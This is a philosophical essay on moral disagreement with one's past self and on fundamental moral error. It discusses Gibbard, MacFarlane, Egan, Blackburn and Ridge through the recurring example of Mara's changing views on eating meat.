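Judgments that something is permissible raise a further problem. Suppose that at 30 Mara thinks eating meat is permissible but dislikes the taste. Never eating meat again would leave none of her desires unsatisfied. Her later self wants her not to eat it. Both selves can have what they want, yet they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.

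Simon Blackburn's example of a household comes closer. If he is inclined to permit smoking in the house and his wife is inclined to forbid it, only one policy can be in force. Mara's two selves share a life, and some of their decisions need coordinating, as when she puts her pension into pig farming at 30 and has to live on the proceeds later. Most of her meals need no such coordination, because nothing she decides at 50 can affect what she had for lunch at 30. Bernard makes a similar complaint about the Greeks and the Indians, who did not need a shared policy.

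### Changing a plan

Allan Gibbard replaces desires with something more like plans. In his lectures *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007), he suggests that to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. People cannot choose their feelings, but a judgement that guilt is unwarranted works much like a plan not to feel it. He treats permission as a restriction on plans, so that to think an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it.

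Mara can disagree with her earlier self even if she dislikes meat, because at 30 she rules out feeling guilty about eating it, and at 50 she plans to feel guilty about eating it whether or not she wants it. A plan can also cover situations the planner will never be in. Gibbard mentions planning for being Brutus on the Ides of March, and Mara at 50 can likewise plan for being 30 again with a ham sandwich in front of her.

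To say when plans are inconsistent, Gibbard uses *hyperplans*. A hyperplan is a complete contingency plan, which settles what to do in every possible circumstance. No real person has one, so a person's view corresponds to the set of all hyperplans that fit what she has decided so far. In a toy version with only two matters to settle, there are four hyperplans:

| Hyperplan | Hurting dogs | Hurting pigs |
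|---|---|---|
| A | Forbids | Forbids |
| B | Forbids | Permits |
| C | Permits | Forbids |
| D | Permits | Permits |

At 30 Mara condemns hurting dogs but accepts what farmers do to pigs, so her set contains only B. At 50 it contains only A. The two sets share no member, so no complete plan for living could include both of her views. To change her mind, she had to rule out B, the plan she used to hold, and allow A, which she had ruled out.

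If she had formed no opinion about pigs at 30, her set would have contained both A and B. Deciding against hurting pigs would then have removed B without adding anything. *Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) describes the hyperplans in someone's set as ways he could become fully decided without changing his mind.

Gibbard can use the same apparatus to answer the Frege–Geach problem about Mara's argument. The premise "If hurting dogs is wrong, then hurting pigs is wrong" excludes B, and the premise "Hurting dogs is wrong" excludes C and D. That leaves only A, which forbids hurting pigs. "Hurting dogs is wrong" stands for the same set, A and B, whether Mara asserts it or puts it after "if", so the argument does not depend on an ambiguity.

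This test works less well for doubt. Suppose that at 40 Mara is unsure about pigs, and her set contains both A and B. It overlaps with her sets at 30 and 50, so her doubt conflicts with neither conviction. Bernard would count it as disagreement, because he thinks that someone who believes the Earth is round disagrees with someone whose credence in that is only 0.5.

Dreier's more general worry is that when one person accepts A and another accepts B, the fact that their sets have no member in common does not explain why they disagree rather than merely differ. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer imagine that Linda plans never to have an abortion and Isha does not rule one out. Each can carry out her plan without getting in the other's way. Gibbard concedes that this can look like a difference in hair colour, but replies that people have good reason to treat such differences as disagreements because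 they work out how to live partly by sharing their thoughts. He accepts that if two people had no way left of working towards agreement, there might be no point in treating their difference as a disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find this hard to believe, because Linda and Isha seem to disagree however entrenched their views become.

Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, puts the objection another way. If one person says "I'm happy" and another says "I'm not", they claim properties that nobody could have together, but they do not contradict each other. Mara does not contradict herself either if she says "I'm happy" at 30 and "I'm not" at 50. Ayars argues that two people's plans for themselves conflict only in this way. She therefore treats the judgement that Mary should leave her marriage as a decision *for Mary*. On that account, Mara's selves share a subject, since both are deciding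 whether Mara at 30 should eat the sandwich. But Ayars thinks that a decision for someone else functions well when it motivates that person, and no decision Mara makes at 50 can motivate her at 30.

Gibbard's reply works better for disagreement within one person than for disagreement between two. He argues that a person who plans over time must rely on some of her earlier conclusions, because she cannot rethink everything at each step. If something seemed obvious to her before, she has to treat that as some reason to accept it, though other considerations can outweigh it. So she cannot treat a conflict with her earlier judgements as she would a change of hair colour. This argument is convincing for what Mara concluded last week, but much less so for a view she gave up long ago and no longer relies on in any of her plans.

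### Taking it back

MacFarlane considers how people treat their old assertions. He once told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. Having tried more kinds of food since then, he thinks he was wrong, and if someone reminded him of the remark, he would take it back. He would not say that fish sticks were tasty at the time, or that he had only meant they were tasty to him.

MacFarlane explains this by making truth relative to whoever is assessing a claim. The boy and the man are talking about the same claim, which is true by the boy's standards and false by the man's. Under his retraction rule, a speaker must take back an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from her present situation. Applied to morality, this means that Mara at 50 rejects the same claim she accepted at 30, and must now withdraw it. She need not have broken any rule by making it, because it was true by the standards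 she had at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on views of this kind, any single spectator will find at most one of two such opposed claims true. The spectator's own standards determine which one.

In *Predicates of Personal Taste*, Kneer tested whether ordinary English speakers follow the rule. In his first experiment, 164 participants read about a five-year-old boy who says that fish sticks are delicious, or that building sandcastles is great fun, and who no longer thinks so twenty years later. Some participants rated the claim that his statement was false, and others rated the claim that he was required to take it back. The average ratings ran from 2.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7. A second experiment, with 87 participants, was about an adult who stopped liking salmon within a few weeks. The averages were 2.4 for falsity and 2.5 for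 retraction, so neither childhood nor the long delay explains the first result.

A third experiment, with 297 participants, added speakers whose tastes had not changed:

| Speaker who once praised the food or activity | "What he said was false" | "He is required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, dislikes it now | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Liked it then and still does | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Disliked it then and still does | 6.0 | 4.3 |

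Participants treated the speaker whose tastes had changed much like the one who had liked the food or activity all along, and very differently from the one who had never liked it. The falsity ratings are strong evidence against MacFarlane's account of taste. The retraction ratings are harder to interpret, because even when participants were sure that a speaker had said something false, they did not clearly agree that he had to take it back. Kneer concludes that no rule requires speakers to retract false assertions, whether about taste or anything else. People may also find it overbearing to require someone to withdraw an old remark about fish sticks.

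Kneer asked only about taste and fun. If people judged Mara's old claim about meat to be false but not the boy's claim about fish sticks, they would be treating moral views differently from tastes, though MacFarlane's own example groups the two together. That result still wouldn't show what the conflict consists in, because Mara might take back her old view just as readily after the drug as after her reading.

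One may also doubt that accepting and rejecting the same claim is enough for disagreement. To explain relative truth, Dreier describes Jane, who says that the Earth has exactly one moon, and June, who says that it has two and lives in a merely possible world where it does. Their claims are contraries, but each is true in the speaker's own world, and it would be odd to say that Jane and June disagree. A relativist needs to explain why Mara at 30 and Mara at 50 disagree if Jane and June do not.

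### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that challenges the idea that people can disagree only if their words refer to the same thing. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is not H₂O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", but when they say that water is not H₂O, they do not contradict anyone on Earth, because they are talking about a different liquid.

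On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame each other. But a different property guides their use of the words. Suppose our use of "right" ultimately depends on whether an act has the best consequences, and theirs on whether it respects certain duties. If a word refers to whatever property guides its use, the two peoples are talking about different things, as with "water". Yet if a visitor from Moral Twin Earth said it was wrong to break a promise in order to do slightly more good, and someone on Earth said it was right, they would seem to disagree.

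Horgan and Timmons aimed this at realists such as Richard Boyd, who holds that there is "a single objective property" that everyone is talking about when they use "good" in moral contexts. Boyd can deny that the two peoples disagree, but then he has to explain away the strong impression that they do. He can also look for an account of reference on which both peoples refer to the same property. Or one can accept that they refer to different properties and give up the assumption that disagreement requires a shared referent.

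Mara's earlier and later selves can reproduce the Moral Twin Earth case within one life. Suppose her use of "wrong" tracks harm to people at 30, and harm to anything that can feel after the drug. If these are different referents, the view that disagreement requires a shared referent implies that her later self doesn't disagree with her earlier one and only uses the word differently. Yet at both ages she used the word to decide what to eat and what to feel guilty about, and she reached opposite conclusions.

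Schroeter and Schroeter argue that this common practical role alone cannot give the word a common referent. They imagine Andy, who calls whatever he plans to do "zing". The only thing he plans to do for its own sake is clasp as many hands as possible. Even if the right thing to do is whatever promotes human flourishing, nothing in Andy's use of "zing" gives us a reason to think it refers to that. It is more natural to take him to mean clasping as many hands as possible.

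An expressivist can agree and say that the clash was always a practical one rather than one of content. Andy is for clasping hands in a situation where other people are for something else, and Mara is against a lunch that she used to accept. This explains why Moral Twin Earth seems to contain a real disagreement. But the badminton players also clash in practice, and so do Yudkowsky's paperclip and pencil machines if they need the same metal. A practical clash may be necessary for disagreement about what to do, but it is not sufficient.

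The philosopher Michael Ridge proposes that people disagree when their advice conflicts. On his definition, they disagree if, speaking honestly, candidly and without hypocrisy, they would give someone advice that she could not rationally combine. The definition expressly covers "two stages of the same person at different times". At 50 Mara would tell a friend not to order the steak. At 30 she would have told her to order whatever she liked. The friend can follow both pieces of advice by ordering beans, so permission is a problem for this account too. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer add that people's advice does not always match their judgements. Mara might now think that her friend ought to give up meat but should reach that conclusion unprompted.

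### Sweets

At 7 Mara loved sweets, and at 50 she finds them sickly. She has no reason to call her younger self mistaken, and few people would say that the two disagree. A theory of disagreement should explain why this case differs from the one about meat.

Stevenson's account correctly implies that the child and the adult do not disagree about sweets, since the child's desire to eat them and the adult's desire to leave them can both be satisfied. It works less well for Parfit's lost wish to be a poet. The boy's desire and the man's cannot both be satisfied, but the man has only stopped caring about poetry, which does not look like disagreement.

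Gibbard can count a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. Mara may then have the same plan at both ages, to eat sweets if she enjoys them and not otherwise. Her plans about meat still differ, because at 50 she plans not to eat it even in the circumstance of being 30, enjoying it and seeing nothing wrong with it. This seems to distinguish correctly between a change in taste and a moral disagreement.

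Bex-Priestley and Shemmer see a difficulty, though they do not think it conclusive. If Mara has to imagine being 30 with every aim and conviction she had then, she imagines someone who plans to order the ham, and it is unclear how she could plan anything else. The circumstances she imagines must therefore exclude some of her states of mind, and Bex-Priestley and Shemmer doubt that there is any method for deciding which. Mara would include her liking for sweets and exclude her old conviction about meat, but she would do so because she already thinks that the wrongness of eating meat does not depend on her opinion of it.

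Bex-Priestley and Shemmer propose that two parties disagree if they have different attitudes and a project they share gives at least one of them a reason to change. Mara at 30 and Mara at 50 are both trying to treat others decently, so one of them probably has such a reason. She shares no comparable project with the child who liked sweets. If she had been training as a pastry cook at 20, though, she might now disagree with her younger self about whether a cake was too sweet, and that seems right. The drawback is that whether two people disagree then depends partly on what they have reason to do, and Bex-Priestley and Shemmer accept that this leaves no robust fact of the matter. For example, someone has to judge whether Mara is still pursuing the same project after the drug.

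These last two accounts come closest, but to apply either one we must already have judged which states of mind or which projects count. That is a reason to doubt that we can define disagreement first and then use the definition to find out which of Mara's changes raised a moral question.

### An earlier judgement as evidence

Even without a settled definition of disagreement with one's earlier self, a person who finds that she used to think otherwise can ask whether that should make her less confident now. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* considers someone who has resolved to stop smoking and then, when tempted, sincerely judges that she should have one last cigarette. The puzzle is how she could rationally keep a resolution she now thinks she should break. The philosopher Richard Holton answers that a resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider. The paper proposes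 instead that she should attend to her disagreement with her past judgement. That disagreement may be a *defeater*, a consideration that takes away her justification for what she now thinks. If so, acting on her present judgement may sometimes be irrational, even though the judgement is sincere.

Suppose Mara, now a vegetarian, is at a barbecue and judges that one bacon sandwich would be fine. Yesterday, knowing the same facts, she judged that it would not. The disagreement gives her some reason to doubt today's judgment, even if she was only about as reliable yesterday as she is now. She has another reason for doubt because the smell of bacon may be swaying her.

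But if past judgements count as evidence, her judgement at 30 should also count somewhat against her vegetarianism. How much depends on what has changed. If she has learned new facts, her earlier verdict should carry little weight, because it rested on a false picture of farms. If her friends changed her mind, she had the same reasons at both ages and drew opposite conclusions, so her position is more like the smoker's. She should not give her old view extra weight just because she held it for decades, since repeating a judgement does not add independent evidence for it.

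Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, asks how far, if at all, a person's obligation to weigh her own change of mind resembles her obligation to weigh disagreement from equally competent people. One difference is that another person can explain herself and reply to objections. Mara at 50 has to reconstruct from memory what she thought at 30, and she may remember a weaker case for eating meat than the one she actually had.

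An earlier judgement also doesn't deserve trust just because it came first or was a resolution. If Mara had resolved to give up meat during a week when the drug made all food disgust her, and only began thinking clearly again at the barbecue, we should doubt her resolution rather than her judgement at the barbecue.

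## Whether one's deepest values could be mistaken

When Mara remembers that she used to think differently about meat, she may wonder whether her current view is right. According to realists, she is wondering whether her belief matches the moral facts. If her view is more like a desire or a plan, as expressivists think, it is less obvious how it could be mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, compares someone who believes that the cat is on the mat with someone who wants it to be there. If the cat is somewhere else, the person who wants it on the mat is unsatisfied but, unlike the believer, not mistaken.

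Expressivists can easily explain what Mara is doing when she calls her view at 30 mistaken, since on their account she is rejecting it. Quasi-realists add that "It is true that eating meat is wrong" just means "Eating meat is wrong", so she can also call her old view false. But this does not explain how she could doubt her current view. Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that such equivalences only let her restate her present opinions, which gives her no way to express the thought that one of them might be wrong.

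### Blackburn's account of self-doubt

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn begins with qualities he admires in people who make moral judgements, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows people who lack these qualities form bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose he is an exception. When he thinks one of his moral views may be mistaken, he is recognising that he might give it up if he had more of these qualities. He cannot examine all his views at once, so he relies on some while he inspects the others, like a sailor repairing his boat at sea.

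This account fits Mara's first two histories well. If she thought at 30 that eating meat was permissible but that she might be wrong, she may have feared that she knew too little about farms, or that her views about dogs and pigs did not fit together. She changed her mind in the first history because she learned more, and in the second because she made her views more coherent. She could also have predicted at 30 that a certain drug would turn her against eating meat, but this would have made her doubt her view only if she thought the drug would improve her judgement.

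The qualities on Blackburn's list can conflict. A year of work in a slaughterhouse would probably leave Mara better informed but less sensitive, and the list does not settle whether she would then be a better judge. Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) therefore appeals to the person's own standards of judgement, which include how much weight she gives each quality.

An improved Mara might see room for further improvement. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. The observer he most admires may admire someone else in the hall, who may admire yet another. The series may end with an observer who is content with her own outlook. If it never ends, what matters is whether the verdict eventually stops changing. If it runs in a circle, the truth is whatever everyone in the circle agrees on. Bex-Priestley means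 only that the best observers believe truths, not that they make anything true. There may be more than one series, since he might admire two observers who would lead him in different directions.

### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that Blackburn's account can explain many of our worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for one kind of error, which he calls fundamental. A moral view is *stable* if it would survive every change that its holder would regard as an improvement, and a fundamental moral error is a stable view that is mistaken. Someone who makes such an error could learn new facts, hear new arguments and widen her sympathies for the rest of her life without discovering it.

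As Bex-Priestley points out, the word "fundamental" is a little misleading here, because an error is fundamental if no change its holder would accept as an improvement could correct it, whatever it is about. A false view about tipping waiters could therefore be a fundamental error, while a false view about whether suffering matters would not be if a good argument would persuade its holder to abandon it.

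Egan's argument runs as follows:

1. Other people can have stable moral views that are mistaken.
2. On Blackburn's account, to think that a moral view of mine is mistaken is to think that some improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. If my view is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
4. So I cannot consistently think that a view of mine is both stable and mistaken.
5. I therefore have a guarantee, before I look at any evidence, against a kind of moral error that other people can make.
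6. But nobody should claim such a guarantee for herself alone.

The first step seems plausible because of cases like Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. No fact or argument that he would welcome could change his mind. Mara can call him mistaken simply by rejecting his view, and she can add that he will never discover his mistake. These claims are compatible because the first expresses her attitude to torture and the second describes his psychology.

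Suppose she believes that her own view that torture is wrong is equally stable, and so that no improvement would lead her to abandon it. She cannot then consistently think the view mistaken, because that would require her to think that some improvement would lead her to abandon it.

Egan calls this unpardonably smug, using Blackburn's own phrase against him. Mara has her guarantee because the view is hers, not because of her intelligence, her reading, or anything else about her that she could compare with Caligula. Ridge adds that anyone who accepts the theory can claim the same guarantee, which makes it doubtful that the position is even coherent. If Mara and a friend had opposite stable views about meat, each would have to consider the other fundamentally mistaken and herself immune to such error.

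### What counts as an improvement

Blackburn (2009), in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, objects to the third step. Egan defines stability by what a person would *regard* as an improvement, but then argues as if he had defined it by what *is* an improvement. Blackburn accepts that a moral view is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denies that it is true merely because no change its holder could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. If Mara at 30 dismisses sympathy for farm animals as sentimentality, her view of meat might be stable only because she would never count greater sympathy as an improvement.

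The philosopher Sebastian Köhler replied in 2015 that Blackburn still had not described the state of mind of someone who thinks this about her own present view. According to expressivists, to judge that a change is an improvement is to approve of it. If Mara thinks that greater sympathy would be an improvement, she already approves of it, so her view of meat is not stable after all. Köhler's reply is convincing because quasi-realists have promised to explain what people are thinking when they say such things, which takes more than using the same words as a realist.

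Ridge agrees that Blackburn's answer is incomplete, but he thinks that Egan confuses what *would* happen with what *could* happen. I can believe that my pen would fall if I dropped it and still allow that it might not, because I have not ruled out every strange possibility. Ridge is similarly confident that nothing would lead him to deny that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He cannot imagine what evidence could do so, but that may be a failure of imagination, so he leaves open a very small chance that some improvement would change his mind. He can therefore think both that his view is stable and that it might be mistaken.

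Egan could respond by strengthening his definition. Ridge calls a view *hyper-stable* if no possible improvement could overturn it. If Mara thought that one of her views was hyper-stable, she could not also think that it might be mistaken. Ridge replies that no one should be so certain of a substantive moral view. Intelligent philosophers defend the error theory, which implies that nothing is really good, and it would be arrogant to give their arguments no credence at all. Anyone who does so is smug already, whether or not she is an expressivist. (Ridge makes an exception for tautologies such as "pleasure is either good or it is not", but nobody else can sensibly doubt those either.)

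Bex-Priestley answers that Mara need not be certain that any of her views is stable. She only has to ask what would follow if one were. On Ridge's distinction, she can think that a view is stable and also that it might be mistaken, because she might be wrong about its stability, but she cannot think that it might be both stable and mistaken. Similarly, she can think that the pen would fall and also that it might not, but not that it might both fall and not fall. An expressivist who accepts Blackburn's account of doubt must therefore believe that, necessarily, if a moral judgement of hers is stable, it is true. Realists have no reason to believe this about themselves. Bex-Priestley seems right, so modesty about particular views does not remove the asymmetry.

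### Whether the asymmetry is objectionable

Some philosophers reject Egan's sixth step instead. *Gibbardian Humility* (Lenman 2014) treats smugness as a vice in conversations between people who disagree. The opposite vice is being so unsure of one's convictions that anyone can change one's mind. People who have to live together need to avoid both, which Lenman thinks mainly requires reciprocity. If Mara wants a farmer to be open to changing his mind about meat, she should be equally open to changing hers. An expressivist can meet this standard as well as anyone. Lenman also suspects that human disagreements are seldom fundamental, and that by talking to each other at all, people normally assume their disagreement is not fundamental.

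Lenman then imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morals strike us as strange and perhaps horrible. No argument could bring them and us to agree. He sees no point in calling them wrong and thinks it better to say they are very different. In his view, moral thought is for working out how to live with one another, and we do not have to live with the Others.

Lenman's advice about conversation is sensible, but Egan's complaint is about what Mara can think, not how she should behave. She could listen patiently to the farmer and still be unable to make sense of the idea that he is right and she is wrong when both their views are stable. Lenman's verdict on the Others also depends heavily on their distance. If they moved in next door and began acting on their morals, we would surely want to say that they were wrong.

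Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who devised Moral Twin Earth, replied to Egan in 2015. They note that many philosophers think it rational to keep one's own view when an equally competent person disagrees, and they infer that favouring one's own judgement in a fundamental disagreement need not be smug. But a person who keeps her view can still allow that the other person may be right, which Blackburn's account seems to prevent. Horgan and Timmons also suggest that the thought "my view might be stable and mistaken" belongs to metaethics, so quasi-realists need not find a place for it in ordinary morality. But people with no interest in metaethics can worry that they are wrong about something and will never be able to see it, even though the technical definition of stability is not part of ordinary morality.

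Bex-Priestley concedes that expressivists have the guarantee in Egan's fifth step. He considers two ways to deny the first step, either of which would make the guarantee less special. Perhaps everyone, including Caligula, would eventually reach the same conclusions through changes they approved of, or perhaps Caligula's judgements are different rather than mistaken. Bex-Priestley cannot believe that Caligula speaks the truth when he says it is right to torture people for no comparable gain, so he accepts the asymmetry. He does not think this makes him smug in the ordinary sense. He can still doubt every one of his moral views, and the only thing he cannot consistently believe is that his false views are beyond correction. Experience has also taught him that other people are about as capable of correcting their views as he is.

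The concession matters more for quasi-realism than for everyday life. Quasi-realists hoped to show that an expressivist could sincerely make any moral claim a realist could make, and Bex-Priestley has found one she cannot. He welcomes this result because if quasi-realists could say everything realists say, it would be hard to explain how their views differed.

Gamester tries to remove the asymmetry by appealing to indeterminacy. He holds that when two *reasonable* outlooks disagree fundamentally, there is no determinate answer for either side to have missed. This treats Mara and a reasonable opponent equally, but it also means neither can say the other is determinately wrong. Someone still has to decide which outlooks are reasonable, and Mara would presumably use her own standards to exclude Caligula's.

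In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor instead takes statements of self-doubt such as "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" to express moral uncertainty. What Mara means then need not involve improvement, and Egan's second step no longer applies. She might be slightly unsure whether eating meat is wrong even supposing that nothing would change her mind.

But expressivists must then explain what moral uncertainty is. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral judgements vary in importance, certitude and robustness, and that expressivists cannot distinguish the three. Mara may be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, but unsure whether eating meat is seriously wrong. The strength of a desire could represent how wrong she thinks something is or how sure she is that it is wrong, but it isn't clear that it could represent both. Ridge's reply to Egan also needs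 a solution to this problem, and he says he is assuming there is one.

### Mistakes in a person's basic preferences

Egan assumes that an expressivist can call *other* people fundamentally mistaken. In *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Daskal (2009) argues that Gibbard cannot always do even this. Daskal focuses on innocent mistakes, where we partly endorse what someone did. If Mara had good grounds at 30 for her false belief that farm animals barely suffer, she made a common kind of innocent mistake. A harder kind occurs when a person's mental constitution leaves him unable to reach the right decision.

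Daskal imagines Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and takes advice only from an idealised version of himself, who is just as keen on murder. On Gibbard's view, people judge what Mortis should do by planning for being Mortis, not for being themselves in his situation. Otherwise two people could make different plans for "his" case without disagreeing. Daskal argues that since nothing in Mortis's mind would let him see what is wrong with murder, it would be unreasonable to deny that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis. If Daskal is right, Gibbard cannot say that Mortis is innocently mistaken.

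In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth (2014) defends Gibbard. He grants that if we plan for being Mortis, we must conclude that murder is the thing to do. But he denies that this prevents us from judging Mortis mistaken.

Kurth also defends Gibbard's claim that someone can form the right plan but do the wrong thing. Daskal illustrates this with Socrates, who must choose in prison between drinking hemlock and escaping. His wife Xanthippe might think that if she were Socrates, she should trust an improved version of Socrates, who would drink the hemlock. But when she considers directly what Socrates should do, she trusts an improved version of herself, who would flee. She can then say that Socrates planned well but acted wrongly. Daskal objects that any reason she has to trust the improved Socrates about what to plan is also a reason to trust him about what to do. Kurth replies that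 this is true only if she doubts her own judgement. If she is confident, she can set her conclusion aside and work out what it would make sense to plan if she did doubt it. Her answer may differ from her conclusion without replacing it.

At 50, Mara can use the same distinction to say that she was right at 30 to rely on her own best judgement, but that eating meat was still wrong.

Mortis is a harder case because someone planning as Mortis arrives at murder whichever question she asks. We can still say that he has a terrible character, but that sounds more like a misfortune than a mistake. An expressivist might do better to reject Daskal's claim that planning for being Mortis commits us to murder. Mara can plan not to murder anyone even if she turns out to be Mortis, provided that she treats his preferences as part of the circumstances she is planning for and doesn't let them control the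 planning. But this raises Bex-Priestley and Shemmer's doubt again, since Mara needs some way to decide which of his states of mind to treat as circumstances.

### A later self with different stable values

Suppose a forecaster tells Mara at 30 that by 70 she will think killing a hen is as bad as killing a child, and that nothing she then regards as an improvement will change her mind. On Egan's argument, other people can be fundamentally wrong but Mara cannot, so it matters whether the 70-year-old counts as Mara or as another person.

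For this purpose, Mara's later self counts as another person. Lenman remarks that an expressivist can condemn his own opinions at other times as easily as someone else's. Bex-Priestley includes his past and future selves among the people he would have to inspect to make sure they were not like Caligula. The guarantee applies only to the views a person has while she is thinking about them, so Mara can say at 30 that her later view will be both stable and mistaken, and at 70 she can say the same about her earlier one. This asymmetry is even harder to justify than the one between two people. Her later self will also be Mara, so she would have to claim the guarantee on the ground that she is Mara now.

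The guarantee does not cover a person's future self, even if she keeps the same view. Suppose that at 30 she thinks eating meat is permissible but is willing to learn more. She fears that by 50 she will still think so and will be too sure of herself to count any new argument as an improvement. Her view would then be stable at 50, but at 30 she can say that this later view may be mistaken. Ridge makes a similar point about a hypothetical, more dogmatic version of himself, whom he would judge by his actual standards.

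Whether Mara's change of mind about hens is an improvement depends on whose standards she uses. Ridge distinguishes three ways to assess a series of changes, which give different results for three routes to her view at 70:

| How Mara reaches her view at 70 | By her standards at 30 | By her standards at each step | By her standards at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns facts about hens that she had always wanted to know | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
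| She goes through stages that she approves of as they come, but would have rejected at 30 | Not an improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| An unwanted drug changes her view and makes her glad of the change | Not an improvement | Not an improvement | Improvement |

If the facts would change her mind, her view at 30 was never stable, and she already has reason to doubt it by her own standards. In the drug case, only the standards the drug gave her favour the change. Those standards are a poor guide, because almost any corruption would count as an improvement if it were enough that the person was pleased with the result.

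The route through stages is the difficult one, the kind of gradual drift that worried Toby Ord. Ridge thinks Egan should define stability by the standards a person has at each step. A person has no rational way to abandon a view that is stable in this sense, which is what Egan needs. On this definition, Mara's view at 30 is unstable, because a series of steps, each of which she would approve by the standards she has at that point, leads her to equate hens with children. But she need not admit at 30 that she is wrong. She can reply that the steps would make her worse, and that her later approval of them would be part of the damage. She can call her later self fundamentally mistaken if she judges by her current standards, but if she agrees to trust each improved self about what would improve her further, she has to treat her later self's opinion as a reason to doubt her current view.

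### Error that nobody could detect

Objectivists can allow for fundamental error without these difficulties. If there is an independent truth about hens and children, Mara's view may fail to match it, however stable her view is. She can think this about her own present view as easily as about Caligula's. Yudkowsky's account also treats Mara and Caligula alike, but it seems to imply that either one's view is correct, in that person's sense of "right", if it survives every revision that person's starting point allows.

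The objectivist has more trouble explaining how anyone could detect a fundamental error. By definition, no change that Mara would count as an improvement will remove it. Only a change that she does not consider an improvement could do so, such as taking a drug that she thinks will damage her judgement. The drug might correct the error, but she would have no reason to expect that before she took it.

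Lenman describes a more general argument by the philosopher Sharon Street, who holds that evolution has strongly influenced our moral attitudes. Street considers it scientifically indefensible to claim that evolution tended to lead us towards independent moral truths. But if it did not, we have no reason to think that our attitudes reflect those truths. A realist may reject the first claim or find another route to moral knowledge. Without one, the possibility of fundamental error could lead to a general doubt about morality.

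Bex-Priestley uses Caligula to raise the same difficulty. A realist will say that Caligula's moral faculties are faulty, but Caligula would say the same about hers, and she has to explain why she should trust her own. An expressivist can answer that she cannot coherently think of herself as cut off from the moral truth, and Bex-Priestley sees this as an advantage of expressivism. It may spare Mara a kind of despair, but her inability to think that she is cut off from the moral truth is poor evidence that she isn't, because at 70 she will be just as unable to think it about the view of hens she holds then.

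In practice, an objectivist and an expressivist would examine their views about meat in much the same way, by learning more and looking for inconsistencies. They differ about what Mara can conclude from the forecast. If she is an objectivist, she can think at 30 that her later self may have found a truth she could never reach by any route she now approves of, though she could not tell at 30 whether her later self had found that truth or merely lost her judgement. If she accepts Blackburn's account and judges by her present standards, she can think the later view is right only if some route she now approves of would lead to it.

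## Tests for telling correction from other value change

Mara at 50 wants to know whether her change of mind about meat corrected an error. She could apply at least six tests, and philosophers have defended versions of all of them. A test can go wrong by counting a corruption as a correction or by rejecting a real correction. It should also apply equally in both directions, so that if Mara passes when a fact turns her against eating meat, she also passes when a fact reconciles her to it.

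### New facts

A change of moral view passes this test if it happened because the person gained a true non-moral belief or gave up a false one. All theories of moral error can account for mistakes of this kind. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and takes it to the park. The puppy is really a simple robot that aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in this way, and he needs no new values to see his mistake.

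Mara passes only in the history where she read about farms. She fails even in the one with the argument about dogs and pigs, because she already knew that pigs feel pain. In the reversed case, a vegetarian Mara passes if she learns that animals suffer much less than she had believed, and fails if the argument about field mice, her friends or a drug changed her mind. The test is too narrow, since a good argument can expose a mistake without adding a fact.

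Learning a truth can also lead someone into moral error, because one mistake sometimes offsets another. Suppose that farm animals suffer moderately, and that this is enough to make eating them wrong. At 30, Mara is a vegetarian who believes that they suffer terribly, but she gives animal suffering too little weight. The two mistakes cancel out, so she correctly concludes that eating them is wrong. When she learns how much they really suffer, she decides that it is too little to matter and starts eating meat. She passes the test even though she has replaced a true moral view with a false one.

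A campaigner could also mislead Mara with a book that describes only the worst farms, even if every sentence in it is true. The obvious remedy is to require that she know all the relevant facts instead of just some new ones, and several philosophers have built theories of value on that idea.

### The fully informed adviser

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. What the informed self would want for the actual person can differ from what the informed self would want for himself. As crazy88 and a co-author point out in an article on such theories, someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Railton was defining what is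 good for a person, not what is morally right, but one can apply the same method to moral views and say that Mara was mistaken at 30 if a fully informed Mara would have wanted her not to eat meat.

Connie Rosati objects that the adviser may be too alien to have any authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must be able to feel for them. But if she lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. In Mara's case, an adviser who fully understood what a pig goes through might need more sympathy than Mara had at 30. Mara was hoping to find out whether that extra sympathy is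 part of knowing the facts or is already a change of values.

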